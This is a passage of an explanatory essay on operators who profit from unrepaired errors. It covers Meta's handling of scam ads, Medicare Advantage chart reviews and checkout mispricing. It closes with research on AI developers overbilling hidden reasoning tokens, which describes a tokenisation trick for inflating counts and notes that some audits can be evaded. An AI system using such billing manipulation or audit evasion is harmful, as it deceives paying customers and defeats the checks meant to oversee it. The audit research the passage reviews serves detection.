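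Facebook answered that estimates are not guarantees and do not affect billing, according to MediaPost's *Meta Must Face Class Action Suit Over Ad Metrics*. Advertisers did pay for the ads that Facebook showed and not for the estimate, but an error can still be profitable if a correct figure would have led customers to spend less. Carolyn Everson, a Facebook vice-president, wrote in an email quoted by Mi3 that if the company had overstated the number of real people, "there is no question that impacted budget allocations". Bigger budgets also push up prices in an auction, so even an advertiser that ignored the estimate may have paid more.

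One plaintiff, DZ Reserve, spent about $1 million on ads. Another, Max Martialis, spent about $379, far too little to justify a lawsuit of its own. Judge James Donato certified a class of US advertisers in 2022, and an appeals court upheld it in 2024. In August 2025, less than two months before the trial, Meta asked to send the claims to private arbitration. Its appeal led Donato to cancel the October trial date. He refused the arbitration request in December, noting that Meta had mentioned arbitration only once in seven years. The law firm Cohen Milstein still lists the case, which began in 2018, as current.

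### Ads placed by fraudsters

Advertisers who pay for bot traffic have at least some reason to complain, but a fraudster who buys ads is satisfied with the service, and the people he defrauds aren't buying anything from the platform.

In a Pulitzer-winning series published in November and December 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters used internal documents to describe how Meta handles such customers. Late in 2024, Meta's staff projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams, illegal casinos and banned goods, including medical products. Staff estimated that "higher risk" scam ads, those with clear signs of fraud, brought in about $7 billion a year and that users saw 15 billion of them a day, which works out to about an eighth of a cent per view.

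Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said the documents gave "a selective view that distorts Meta's approach to fraud and scams". He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads, and said Meta had later found the true number to be lower, but declined to give it. He said Meta had made the estimate to check its planned spending on fighting fraud, and that the spending went ahead. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content in 2025.

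The 58% is a complaint rate, so it has the same weakness as Baltimore's contested tickets. Users may report fewer scams because they see fewer, or because their earlier reports achieved nothing. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these. Those reports concerned messages, not ads, but a user whose report was ignored may not bother to file another.

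### What a 95% threshold implies

Before each auction, Meta's software estimates the chance that the advertiser is committing fraud. Meta bans an advertiser only if the estimate reaches 95%.

Elkan's rule, worked backwards, gives the costs that this threshold implies. Banning 100 advertisers who each have a 95% chance of being scammers would stop about 95 scammers and hit five honest businesses. An operator that sets its threshold there therefore treats one wrongly banned advertiser as 19 times as bad as one scammer left in place. The same calculation works for other thresholds:

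| Threshold for a ban | Scammers left in place that count as much as one wrong ban |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 91% | about 10 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

The 91% row corresponds to the English jurist William Blackstone's principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Meta requires more certainty to refuse to sell someone an ad than this principle implies for criminal punishment.

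Like the benefits agency that acts on a 30% chance of fraud, Meta knowingly tolerates the errors its threshold produces. Of 1,000 advertisers with a score of 90%, about 900 are scammers if the scores are accurate, and Meta lets all 1,000 keep advertising because it doesn't know which 100 are honest. The agency announced its policy, but Meta's users learned of the threshold from Reuters.

There are decent reasons for a high threshold. A small shop that finds its customers through Instagram could go out of business over a wrong ban, and software can easily mistake a new company for a scam because both have short histories. A ban may also achieve little, because banned scammers come back. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to the state's complaint, a banned scammer can return "in the time it takes to provide a new email address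 or phone number". If a ban stops a scammer for only an hour, a ratio of 19 could be right even for someone who cares about victims as much as advertisers. But Meta is partly responsible for how easily scammers return, since it could check who its advertisers are.

The 19-to-1 ratio looks much worse in dollars. Suppose a wrongly banned shop loses $5,000 in profit before it gets its account back. For the ratio to hold, a scammer left in place must do no more than about $263 of harm. Christopher Calise, an Oregon man who is suing Meta, lost about $49 trying to buy a car-engine kit from a fake ad. Six such losses would exceed that limit. Investment scams do far more damage. In one stock fraud that used Facebook and Instagram ads, the FBI seized $214 million.

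Every ban loses Meta a customer, whether or not the ban is correct. If the company looked only at this year's advertising income, it would therefore set the threshold even higher than 95%, and would never ban anybody. Meta does ban people, which means it gives some weight to its users, its reputation or the law. Stone said that neither users nor legitimate advertisers want scams, "and we don't want it either".

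But Meta was more patient with big customers, which concern for honest advertisers doesn't explain. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. Wrongly banning a big customer costs more, but a fraudster with a big budget also reaches more victims. Four campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month.

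### Charging suspects more

If Meta puts the probability that an advertiser is a scammer below 95% but still considers fraud likely, it charges the advertiser more. Meta calls this a "penalty bid", and in 2024 its staff described it as a centrepiece of their work against scams.

Suppose a suspected scammer bids $10 per thousand views and the next-highest bid is $6. The suspect would normally win and pay about $6. If Meta requires suspects to outbid the next bidder by 50%, the suspect pays $9 and Meta earns $3 more from the same scam. If the next bid is $8, the suspect would need to bid $12, so he loses. The honest bidder wins and pays just enough to beat the third-highest bid, perhaps $5, whereas Meta would have earned $8 from the suspect. The surcharge can therefore raise or lower Meta's income, depending on how far scammers outbid other advertisers.

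Uren points out in *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal* (2025) that Meta profits from the surcharge it imposes on scammers, which may encourage the company to accept risky ads. Stone said that the surcharge was meant to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests in the following months showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the surcharge cost Meta money, though probably less than banning the same advertisers would have.

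The surcharge also complicates the 19-to-1 calculation. Meta charges advertisers just below the threshold more, so the choice at 95% is between a ban and a higher price. The ratio is then between the extra harm a ban does to an honest business, compared with the higher price, and the harm a scammer does while paying that price. That makes the threshold somewhat easier to defend if the surcharge drives most scammers away, but no easier if they pay it. Beijing Tengze Technology, one of Meta's 200 largest advertisers worldwide, was paying extra after Meta found that more than half of its ads broke the rules on deceptive practices. Meta said it later cut ties with the company, whose registered address Reuters found to be on a residential street in a mountain town.

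### Fines, revenue limits and identity checks

Meta's staff expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam ads. In a November 2024 document, they wrote that the company earned $3.5 billion every six months from the scam ads with the highest legal risk, and that this almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". The expected fines were less than a third of six months' income from these ads, so the search condition fails even though the staff treated the fines as certain.

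According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation instead of voluntarily vetting advertisers more. Stone said acting only when forced is not the company's policy.

For the first half of 2025, managers told the team that vets suspicious advertisers not to take action that would cost more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue, or about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager in charge wrote. Stone said the number came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Uren concludes that giving up $135 million would still leave Meta with a $16 billion problem. That comparison is a little unfair, because the $16 billion is for a whole year and the $135 million is for half of one. Also, Meta doesn't lose the full price of an ad it removes, because the next bidder takes the space. If the next bidder pays 90% as much, $135 million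 would cover the removal of $1.35 billion in ads, about a sixth of the $8 billion half-year total.

The team had a further reason to keep the threshold high. The limit also covered honest ads blocked by mistake, so every wrong ban left less money under the limit for removing scammers. Meta planned to cut the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027.

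Meta could also have checked every advertiser's identity. Google says it has verified more than 90% of its advertisers. Meta's staff estimated that universal checks would cost about $2 billion to introduce and could lose the company up to 4.8% of total revenue, or nearly $8 billion a year at 2024 levels. Meta decided to verify all advertisers only where lawmakers required it. Stone answered that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside tools with more impact. He also said 70% of Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

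Taiwan's regulators required Meta to verify advertisers and threatened to fine it $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and it hurried to comply. Taiwan's digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96% and scam ads impersonating people by 94%, though it was also scanning Meta's ads with its own software. In Meta's tests, verification alone immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the markets that required it. Taiwan collected only about $590,000 in fines during 2025. But Meta's systems showed the blocked ads more often to users in other countries, which moved the harm there and recovered much of the revenue.

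Japanese regulators, who were also considering mandatory checks, judged Meta by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the ads it runs. Meta's staff identified the most common searches, ran them repeatedly and deleted the scams they found, aiming to make bad ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not introduce the checks. Stone said the practice was not misleading because Meta removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. That is true of the ads it deleted, but because staff had cleaned up the results of the searches inspectors run, those searches no longer gave a fair sample of the remaining ads.

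### The China team

China blocks Facebook but lets Chinese companies advertise on it to users abroad. These ads brought Meta more than $18 billion in 2024, and Meta calculated that about 19% of that, more than $3 billion, came from scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content.

Meta set up a team that cut banned ads' share of its revenue from China from 19% to 9% during the second half of 2024. At that year's sales, the difference is worth about $1.8 billion a year. According to a document from late 2024, Meta had asked the team to pause its work "as a result of Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta then disbanded the team and lifted a freeze on admitting new Chinese ad agencies. By mid-2025, the share was back up to about 16%.

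Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its disbanding. He said Zuckerberg's instruction was to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. He also said that Meta's systems had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese business partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. In *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals 'disappointing' ad fraud epidemic* (Lazarus, 2025), Stone adds that Meta's teams had doubled their target for reducing scams and that user reports had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months. The rise from 9% to 16% happened in the country that Meta's staff called its top "Scam Exporting Nation", so the new approach evidently worked less well there, though a worldwide effort could well be a better use of staff than one aimed at a single country.

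Meta knew by then that it could halve the share, because it had already done so. In May 2025, its staff found 800 Chinese accounts that had run $28 million of banned ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts belonging to partner agencies, whose flagged ads stay up until a person has reviewed them. When asked whether Meta would punish the agencies, an employee said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". After checking that colleagues in charge of ad growth wouldn't object, the staff proposed closing accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the $28 million. Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it had removed many dozens of accounts.

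Robodebt's managers also carried on after they learned of the flaw, but unlike Meta, they never had a working repair to withdraw. Of these cases, the China team comes closest to an experiment, because Meta measured the error before, during and after the repair.

### How victims have fared in court

In 2026, US courts have mostly ruled against people who lost money to scam ads. The main obstacle to their claims is Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects websites from liability for what other people post.

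In March, Judge Richard Seeborg in California ruled on two suits over ads that had lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks at inflated prices. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes both rulings. In *Suddeth*, two financial advisers whose likenesses the scammers had used complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the ads. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had chosen the content. In *Bouck*, investors alleged that Meta's AI tools had written some of the ads' text and made some of the pictures. Seeborg held that Section 230 doesn't protect a company's own creations.

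Horwitz had seen such a tool at work when he tested Meta's checks with ads asking people whether they wanted to earn 10% a week. Meta's software suggested adding "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promising a steady income from a "proven system". He declined, and Meta ran his own version.

Meta argued in *Bouck* that it hadn't known about the fraud because software, not people, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg found this "confounding". Meta had decided to use software, he wrote, and "does not now get to claim it had no idea what was going on". Goldman's blog criticises him for deciding so quickly when a machine's operator knows something, and the question does deserve more than a paragraph. But if he had accepted Meta's argument, operators could have avoided knowledge of any error by automating the check.

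The investors' victory lasted until June, when Seeborg dismissed the case under a 1998 federal law that bars most class actions under state law over false statements that lead people to buy shares. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the ads, but that argument brought their claims under the 1998 law. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July, with nearly $30 million in alleged losses between them, according to Law360's *Meta Slips Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Scam Ads, For Now*. The two advisers tried again with a narrower claim about WhatsApp groups, and Law360's *Meta Nears Ax Of Suits Over Pump-And-Dump Facebook Ads* reports that in August the judge called Meta's arguments for dismissal "very compelling". In Baltimore, a judge rejected a suit by owners of vacant houses that scammers had advertised as their own, according to MediaPost's *Meta Prevails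 In Battle Over Scam Real Estate Ads*.

Calise, who lost the $49, has got further with a different argument, that Meta broke a promise in its terms of service to take "appropriate action" against harmful content. In September 2025 Judge Jeffrey White allowed the claim to proceed and found Meta's disclaimer of liability for third-party ads "unconscionable". Meta has appealed, arguing that its rules bind users, not the company, and that the disclaimer is reasonable for a free service, according to MediaPost's *Meta Urges Appeals Court To Throw Out Suit Over Scam Ads*. Seeborg, in the same district, had interpreted a similar promise in Meta's favor in *Bouck*.

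Governments have begun to sue Meta too. Rhode Island sued in October 2026, after California's Santa Clara County did in May. The state wants penalties for each violation, refunds for consumers, a court-appointed monitor and the return of Meta's profits from the ads. Returning the profits, like a refund, would only take back what Meta gained, so the incentive to look for fraud would have to come from the penalties.

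### A duty to repay

In September 2026 a German court held Meta liable for fake investment ads that used the name and image of a financial website and its founder. It ordered Meta to remove such ads and pay damages. The website had reported nearly 260 violations, according to The News International's *Meta hit by German court ruling over fake ads* (2026).

Under new European Union payment rules, which negotiators agreed in November 2025, banks will have to refund customers in some kinds of fraud. A platform that was told about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it will owe the bank that money, as Linklaters explains. Negotiators considered wider liability for technology companies but dropped it, according to Freshfields. The European Parliament's economic committee approved the rules in May 2026, as MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026)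 reports. They will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so not before 2028.

The duty begins only when someone reports a scam, so it gives platforms a reason to deal with reports but not to look for unreported scams or to lower a threshold from 95%. A platform that ignores 96% of valid reports could owe a great deal. Meta's staff had estimated that a broader rule, making the company liable for its users' scam losses in Europe and Britain, would cost it up to $9.3 billion. That is more than the $7 billion a year it was earning worldwide from its riskiest scam ads.

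## Not knowing, not looking and not telling

Meta's staff had estimated how much the company earned from scam ads, while managers at National Highways apparently did not suspect for years that their cameras lagged behind the signs. The people losing money could not have told the two cases apart, because in both the flaw went unrepaired. An operator that leaves a flaw unrepaired may not know about it, may be avoiding finding out, or may know and be keeping quiet.

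### Telling the three apart

| State of the operator | Evidence that would show it | What might fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | No warning reached anyone who could act, and staff repaired the flaw soon after one did | More testing, and complaints that reach the people who run the system |
| Not looking | Somebody had a warning and a check was cheap, but a manager refused it, cancelled it or limited it to one kind of error | A duty to check, or a penalty for avoiding the check |
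| Not telling | Reports or emails describe the flaw, or staff correct only the cases of people who complain | Protection for employees who speak out, and a penalty for concealment |

A remedy for one state can be useless or harmful in another. Protecting whistleblowers achieves nothing if nobody inside knows about the flaw, and punishing only the operators that know can discourage others from looking. The US False Claims Act deals with the second problem by counting deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Under the Act, people who cheat the federal government can owe three times the loss plus penalties. Prosecutors have to prove only that somebody had a warning and chose not to follow it up. That can still be difficult, because people seldom record a decision not to check.

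The blame an operator deserves for not looking depends on the strength of the warning and the cost of the check. A manager who gets one odd complaint and decides against a $50,000 review has done nothing unusual. After a hundred complaints about the same fault, that decision is much harder to excuse, even though the manager still doesn't know whether the complaints are right.

One organisation can be in all three states at once. Before Robodebt began, one department's lawyers had put their doubts about income averaging in writing, and the paper that went to Cabinet left them out. To find out what an operator knew, an investigator has to ask which people knew and whether they could have stopped the charges.

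### Choosing not to find out

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people avoid learning that they are hurting somebody. Each chooser picked either $6 for himself and $1 for a stranger (option A) or $5 for each of them (option B). When choosers could see all four amounts, 74% gave up a dollar and took B.

Other choosers saw only their own payments. They knew that a coin toss had decided whether they were playing the version above or one with the stranger's payments swapped, which made A better for both people. They could find out which version it was for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. Among everyone playing the first version, all those who did not click took A, and only 37% of the whole group took B.

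If the chooser doesn't click, taking A is not obviously unfair, because either option gives the stranger $3 on average and A gives the chooser a dollar more. The harm comes from the decision not to click. A purely selfish person would take A whatever the button revealed, so he has no reason to avoid the information. Only people who would feel obliged to take B if they knew it was better for the stranger gain from ignorance. By the same logic, a manager with a conscience might refund an error that was reported to her but avoid ordering the review that would find it.

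Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, tested whether people had skipped the click out of laziness or impatience. They replaced the button with two folders, one that revealed the stranger's payments and one that did not, so looking and not looking took the same effort. They also arranged the payments so that the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. The share of fair choices fell from 78% with full information to 22% when people could avoid the information, and 53% chose to stay ignorant. Only 27 people made choices, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the direction matches the original experiment.

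Vu, Soraperra and colleagues' *Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants avoided information that they could easily have had. The option to avoid it made generous choices 15.6 percentage points less common, compared with 37 points in the original experiment. Most people look when the information is free, but searching for errors usually costs an operator money.

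### Bad news gets a second check

People who do look can still treat the answer differently depending on whether they like it. In *Motivated Skepticism* (1992), the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez asked students to test their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the researchers had invented. The test strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. The researchers told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. Students who got the bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. A finance office that investigates a shortfall but accepts a surplus is doing much the same thing, even if it intends no dishonesty.

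Self-interest can also affect people's arithmetic. Exley and Kessler (2024), in *Motivated Errors*, ran three sets of experiments in which people could use a mistake to justify keeping money for themselves. Participants made mistakes in addition when a wrong total excused a selfish choice, but not when the researchers removed the selfish motive, so they were able to add correctly. However, an earlier abstract of the paper, which gives the number of subjects as 5,432, reports that on two harder kinds of problem selfish motives made some mistakes worse and reduced others. We would expect this if people think more carefully when the right answer earns them money, and it suggests that an operator's staff will be good at finding errors that cost the operator money.

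Unwelcome news may also lose its effect over time. Marginal Revolution's *The dynamics of motivated beliefs* (2020) quotes the abstract of an experiment by the economist Florian Zimmermann, which found that positive feedback changed people's beliefs lastingly, while negative feedback changed them only for a short time, partly because people recalled it less well. Paying people to hold accurate beliefs weakened the pattern, which is encouraging for anyone designing payments for operators.

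### From one person to an organisation

In these experiments, the person who avoids the information keeps the money. An employee who leaves a billing error alone usually gains nothing directly, though she may keep a good appraisal or avoid a quarrel. An organisation also has people whose job is to look, such as internal auditors, and it keeps files, which don't fade as memories do. If each of five managers independently had a 60% chance of looking into a warning, there would be a 99% chance that at least one of them would look.

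But managers in one office do not decide independently. According to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a person can maintain a biased belief much more easily when all their peers share it. Sharing a decision may also weaken responsibility. In another of Dana, Weber and Kuang's treatments, several people chose at once, and the stranger got the fair payment if at least one of them picked it. Selfish choices increased, even though everyone had full information. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) argues that the more likely cause there is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person leaves the duty to the others. The English camera case is similar, because four organisations each handled part of the process.

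Fahrenwaldt and colleagues suggest that the important feature of these situations is that an observer cannot infer a person's intentions, because the person might have been short of time or overwhelmed. These excuses are weak in a laboratory, where the click takes a second, but they are often true in a benefits office, so deliberate avoidance is much harder to prove in a real organisation than in an experiment.

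Linsey McGoey, a sociologist who studies organisations directly, argues in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can be an asset because it helps institutions keep resources and deny liability after a crisis. Her main case is the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of Ketek, an antibiotic that researchers later linked to liver failure. Her work is useful because it describes ignorance as something a group produces through its routines, without any one person deciding to be ignorant. Its weakness is that case studies start from disasters, and cases chosen because ignorance turned out to be convenient cannot show how often organisations ignore things at their own expense.

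The economists Bénabou and Tirole wrote in 2016 that motivated beliefs respond to costs, benefits and stakes. If that holds for organisations, operators should know less about errors that bring them more money, a prediction that does not depend on picking cases.

### One-way chart reviews in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. Under its Medicare Advantage programme, private insurers cover the patients, and the government pays the insurer a fixed sum each month for every member, with more for sicker ones. Roughly:

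monthly payment = base rate × risk score

The risk score depends on things like age and rises with each serious condition on record. Suppose the base rate is $1,000 a month. A member scores 0.5 for age and sex, 0.2 for diabetes and 0.3 for heart failure, so the insurer gets $1,000 a month for her. If she doesn't have heart failure, the correct payment is $700 a month, and the insurer is overpaid by $3,600 a year.

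Doctors record patients' conditions as diagnosis codes on their claim forms. Doctors who are paid for each service have little reason to list every condition, so insurers hire coders to read patients' medical charts and pick out conditions that the doctors left off. *Special Master's Report and Recommendation Regarding Motion for Summary Judgment* (Segal, 2025) describes how this worked at UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer. Segal is a retired judge whom a federal court in California appointed to advise it on a lawsuit against the company.

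UnitedHealth's coders worked blind, without knowing which codes the doctor had submitted. If a doctor had claimed diabetes and heart failure, and the coder found diabetes and kidney disease in the chart, then kidney disease might be missing from the claim and heart failure might not belong on it. The government alleged that UnitedHealth sent in the new codes but "buried its head in the sand" and did nothing about the doubtful ones.

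Benjamin Poehling, a former employee, filed the suit in 2011, and the Justice Department took it over in 2017, according to KFF Health News' *UnitedHealth Wins Ruling Over $2B in Alleged Medicare Advantage Overpayments*. The government listed 27.9 million codes that doctors had submitted but UnitedHealth's coders had not found. Its expert calculated that 1.97 million of these had raised payments, by about $2.1 billion in total, or roughly $1,070 each. Most of the others did not affect payments, because codes are grouped into categories and the government pays the same for a category however many of its codes a patient has.

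UnitedHealth answered that a coder's failure to find support for a doctor's code does not prove the code wrong. Pages may be missing, the handwriting may be bad, or the coder may have run out of time. This is a good argument. Suppose 5% of doctors' codes have no support in the chart, and a coder reports none of these but also overlooks 10% of the codes that do have support. Then about two-thirds of the codes the coder doesn't report are supported.

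- Of 1,000 codes, 50 are unsupported. The coder leaves those out, along with 95 sound ones, so only 34% of the 145 missing codes are wrong.
- If a second coder reads the same charts and makes independent mistakes, the two overlook only about 10 sound codes in common. Of the codes that neither found, 84% are wrong.

UnitedHealth gave some charts a second blind reading for the years 2014 to 2016. The two coders' mistakes would not have been fully independent, because both would have struggled with the same handwriting. Even so, a code that neither trained reader had found deserved a check, and the company trusted the same coders enough to bill for the conditions they added.

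The government accused UnitedHealth of not looking for wrong codes, but its own case assumed that every missing code was wrong. Nobody on its side had compared a single code with a chart, and Segal held that it therefore had no evidence of any overpayment. She also found insufficient evidence that UnitedHealth had the state of mind that the law requires, and in March 2025 she recommended judgment for the company. If a third of the disputed payments were wrong, the overpayment would be about $700 million, but neither side sampled the charts to estimate the real figure.

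Other rules may have encouraged insurers not to look for errors. An insurer must return an overpayment within 60 days of having "identified" it, so an insurer that identifies nothing faces no deadline. In January 2014 the Medicare agency proposed requiring chart reviews to search for both overpayments and underpayments, but it dropped the proposal that May. UnitedHealth could reasonably point to this as a sign that reviews that looked only for underpayments were allowed. The government replied that insurers already had a duty to correct codes that their own reviews cast doubt on.

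### How the cases ended

Arnold & Porter's *Special Master Recommends Dismissing Long-Running Medicare Advantage FCA Case* (2025) describes Segal's recommendation but predates the Justice Department's objection to it in April 2025. The decision is up to the district judge, Fernando Olguin. The newest article listed in Law360's *United States of America v. United Health Group, Inc. et al* is from May 2025, when UnitedHealth asked the court to let the report stand.

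An earlier suit, *Swoben*, also ended in the insurers' favour. In 2016 a federal appeals court held in that case that an insurer cannot honestly certify its data, as it must every year, if it designs its chart reviews to avoid finding wrong codes. But in October 2017 Judge John Walter dismissed the government's complaint against UnitedHealthcare. Crowell & Moring's *Advantage United Healthcare* (2017) attributes the dismissal to a vague "shotgun pleading". Neither Walter nor Segal approved of one-way reviews. The government lost before Walter because its complaint was not specific enough, and before Segal because it had no proof.

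Other insurers have settled, so the allegations remain untested. In 2023 Cigna agreed to pay $172 million, partly over a claim that it used chart reviews to add codes but ignored the codes that the reviews failed to support. ABC News' *In Settling Fraud Case, N.Y. Medicare Advantage Insurer, CEO Will Pay* (2024) reports that Independent Health, an insurer in western New York, and the chief executive of its analytics arm agreed to pay up to $100 million over conditions that the government called exaggerated or non-existent. The Department of Justice's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M to Settle False Claims Act* (2026) announced that the non-profit had settled in October 2026 for $1.44 million over "submitting or failing to delete" invalid codes.

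Auditors who read charts have found unsupported codes. A federal audit concluded that UnitedHealthcare had probably overbilled Medicare by at least $46.9 million in 2020 and 2021 (Cathell, 2026, *Minnesota-based UnitedHealthcare overbilled Medicare by $47 million*). The $2.1 billion in the lawsuit is far larger, but it covers different years and codes, so comparing the two amounts reveals little.

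### Neglect, and a test of direction

Ordinary neglect could explain much of this without any avoidance, and it is common enough that it should be the first guess. Staff are busy, software is old, and when a fault involves several departments, none of them takes responsibility for it.

A merely careless operator can be expected to overlook errors that cost it money for about as long as errors that bring money in. An operator that avoids unwelcome answers can be expected to repair the costly errors quickly and leave the profitable ones running. To tell the two explanations apart, an auditor can collect one system's errors of both kinds and compare how long they lasted.

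Few operators publish dates, so researchers usually have only a count of the errors present on a given day. That count mixes two things:

errors present = new errors per week × average number of weeks each one lasts

If a shop creates 100 overcharges and 100 undercharges a week, and overcharges last six weeks but undercharges only two, an inspector will find about 600 overcharges and 200 undercharges. But the inspector would find the same numbers if every error lasted two weeks and the shop created 300 overcharges and 100 undercharges a week. A lopsided count is evidence that the shop avoids looking for overcharges only if both kinds of error arise about equally often.

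Shop checkouts provide the best-known error counts. For *Price Check* (1996), the US Federal Trade Commission worked with state inspectors who compared scanned prices with those on the shelf or in advertisements. About 4.8% of items scanned at the wrong price, with 2.24% overcharged and 2.58% undercharged, so the errors slightly favoured customers. A larger follow-up in 1998 found that about one item in 30 was mispriced, and undercharges were again common. If shops create both kinds of error equally often, the 1996 figures imply that undercharges lasted about 15% longer on average than overcharges.

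This is evidence against a strong version of the argument, that operators' errors always drift in their favour. It also shows that operators neglect errors that lose them money, since these shops undercharged on about one item in 39. Careless updating alone can produce both undercharges and overcharges. A store undercharges if it takes down a sale sign but leaves the sale price in the computer, and overcharges if it resets the computer but leaves the sign up.

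However, overcharges are unusually hard to hide at a checkout. The customer has seen the shelf price, gets a receipt and can complain on the spot, so overcharges are corrected sooner but undercharges are not. The balance between the two in the shops could therefore mean that the owners were equally careless about both, or that they ignored overcharges and the customers found them.

Medicare Advantage lacks that correction. Patients rarely see their codes and lose nothing directly from an extra one, and the government sees a chart only if it asks. In 2019 the US health department's inspector general reported that more than 99% of the chart reviews it studied added diagnoses, and fewer than 1% deleted any. An even-handed review should also add more codes than it deletes, because doctors omit conditions more readily than they invent them. If doctors omitted ten conditions for every one they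 wrongly claimed, about 91% of corrections would be additions. To reach 99%, they would have to omit 99 for every one they wrongly claimed. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that reviewers looked only for missing codes.

A better test would measure two periods for each error, the time until somebody first warned the operator and the time from the warning to the repair. Customers' complaints mainly affect the first. The operator controls the second, whether the error is an overcharge or an undercharge. If a company repairs undercharges two weeks after a warning and overcharges of similar size and difficulty after nine months, carelessness alone will not explain the difference. The gap would still not prove intent, since a finance department may chase shortfalls simply because its monthly report has a line for them. That would reduce the blame, but customers would need the same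 remedy, a check for both overcharges and undercharges.

The dates would have to come from the operator's own repair log, which contains only errors that somebody found. If customers spot four of ten overcharges within a week and nobody ever spots the other six, while staff find ten undercharges after a month, overcharges will appear in the log to last a week at most and undercharges a month. Yet six of the ten overcharges will still be running.

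## AI developers and errors that raise their revenue or their scores

Shoppers catch overcharges because they can compare the receipt with the price on the shelf. A business that buys answers from an AI model often has nothing to check its bill against. The model's developer counts the units it bills, and it also publishes many of the test scores that persuade people to buy. The developer's bills, test scores and user ratings can all be wrong in its favour, but only the bills clearly fit the definition of a profitable error.

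### Charging for text that customers can't see

Language models read and write text in tokens (words or fragments of words), and developers usually charge business customers by the token. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) explains that most large developers send the customer only the final answer and perhaps a summary of the working, but charge for all the tokens in the answer and the full working. In the paper's example, a single request used 2,624 reasoning tokens.

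At $40 per million tokens, that working would cost about 10 cents. If the developer's meter counted 20% too many tokens, the customer would pay 2 cents extra, or about $21,000 over a million such requests, and would have no text to check the count against. The developer would profit from the error because the contract sets a price per token and it would be billing for tokens that do not exist. This could happen without fraud if, for example, software counted a reply twice whenever a connection dropped, and the error would look like an unusually good margin in the developer's accounts.

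Even when customers can read the text, the developer can miscount its tokens, because a model can build the same word in several ways. "Unhappiness" might be one token, two ("un" and "happiness"), or eleven single letters. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) points out that a developer could therefore bill for more tokens than the model generated without changing the reply. If developers published the probabilities from which the model picks each token, customers could spot an implausible split such as the eleven letters. A dishonest developer could not then find the longest plausible split in any reasonable time, but the researchers wrote a shortcut algorithm that still overcharged users, in many cases for a significant gain.

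One proposed remedy is to charge the same price for every character. This is the only pricing rule under which a developer gains nothing by misreporting, and the developer could set the price to keep its average profit margin the same. Customers can count the characters in an answer but not in hidden reasoning, so the remedy covers only the charge for visible text.

Developers have a fair reason to hide a model's reasoning, since a competitor could train its own model on it, so several proposed checks leave the reasoning hidden. Under *CoIn* (2025), the developer supplies digital fingerprints of the hidden text, which let a customer confirm the number of tokens without reading them. *CoIn* also tests whether the text is related to the question and answer. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how long the reasoning should have been.

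Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, propose a trusted outside auditor who sends the developer one query after another. The mathematics comes from the theory of fair games, and it works roughly like a series of bets:

1. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes part of it on each reply, betting that the developer has misreported the tokens.
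2. The auditor sets the odds so that the bets gain nothing on average against an honest developer. An honest developer then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever seeing the pot reach $20.
3. Against a dishonest developer the pot tends to grow, so the auditor can accuse any developer whose pot passes $20.

In theory, this eventually catches every pattern of misreporting, and the researchers tried it on Llama, Gemma and Ministral models. However, *Token Inflation* (2026) reports that a dishonest developer could get past several of the proposed audits, including CoIn.

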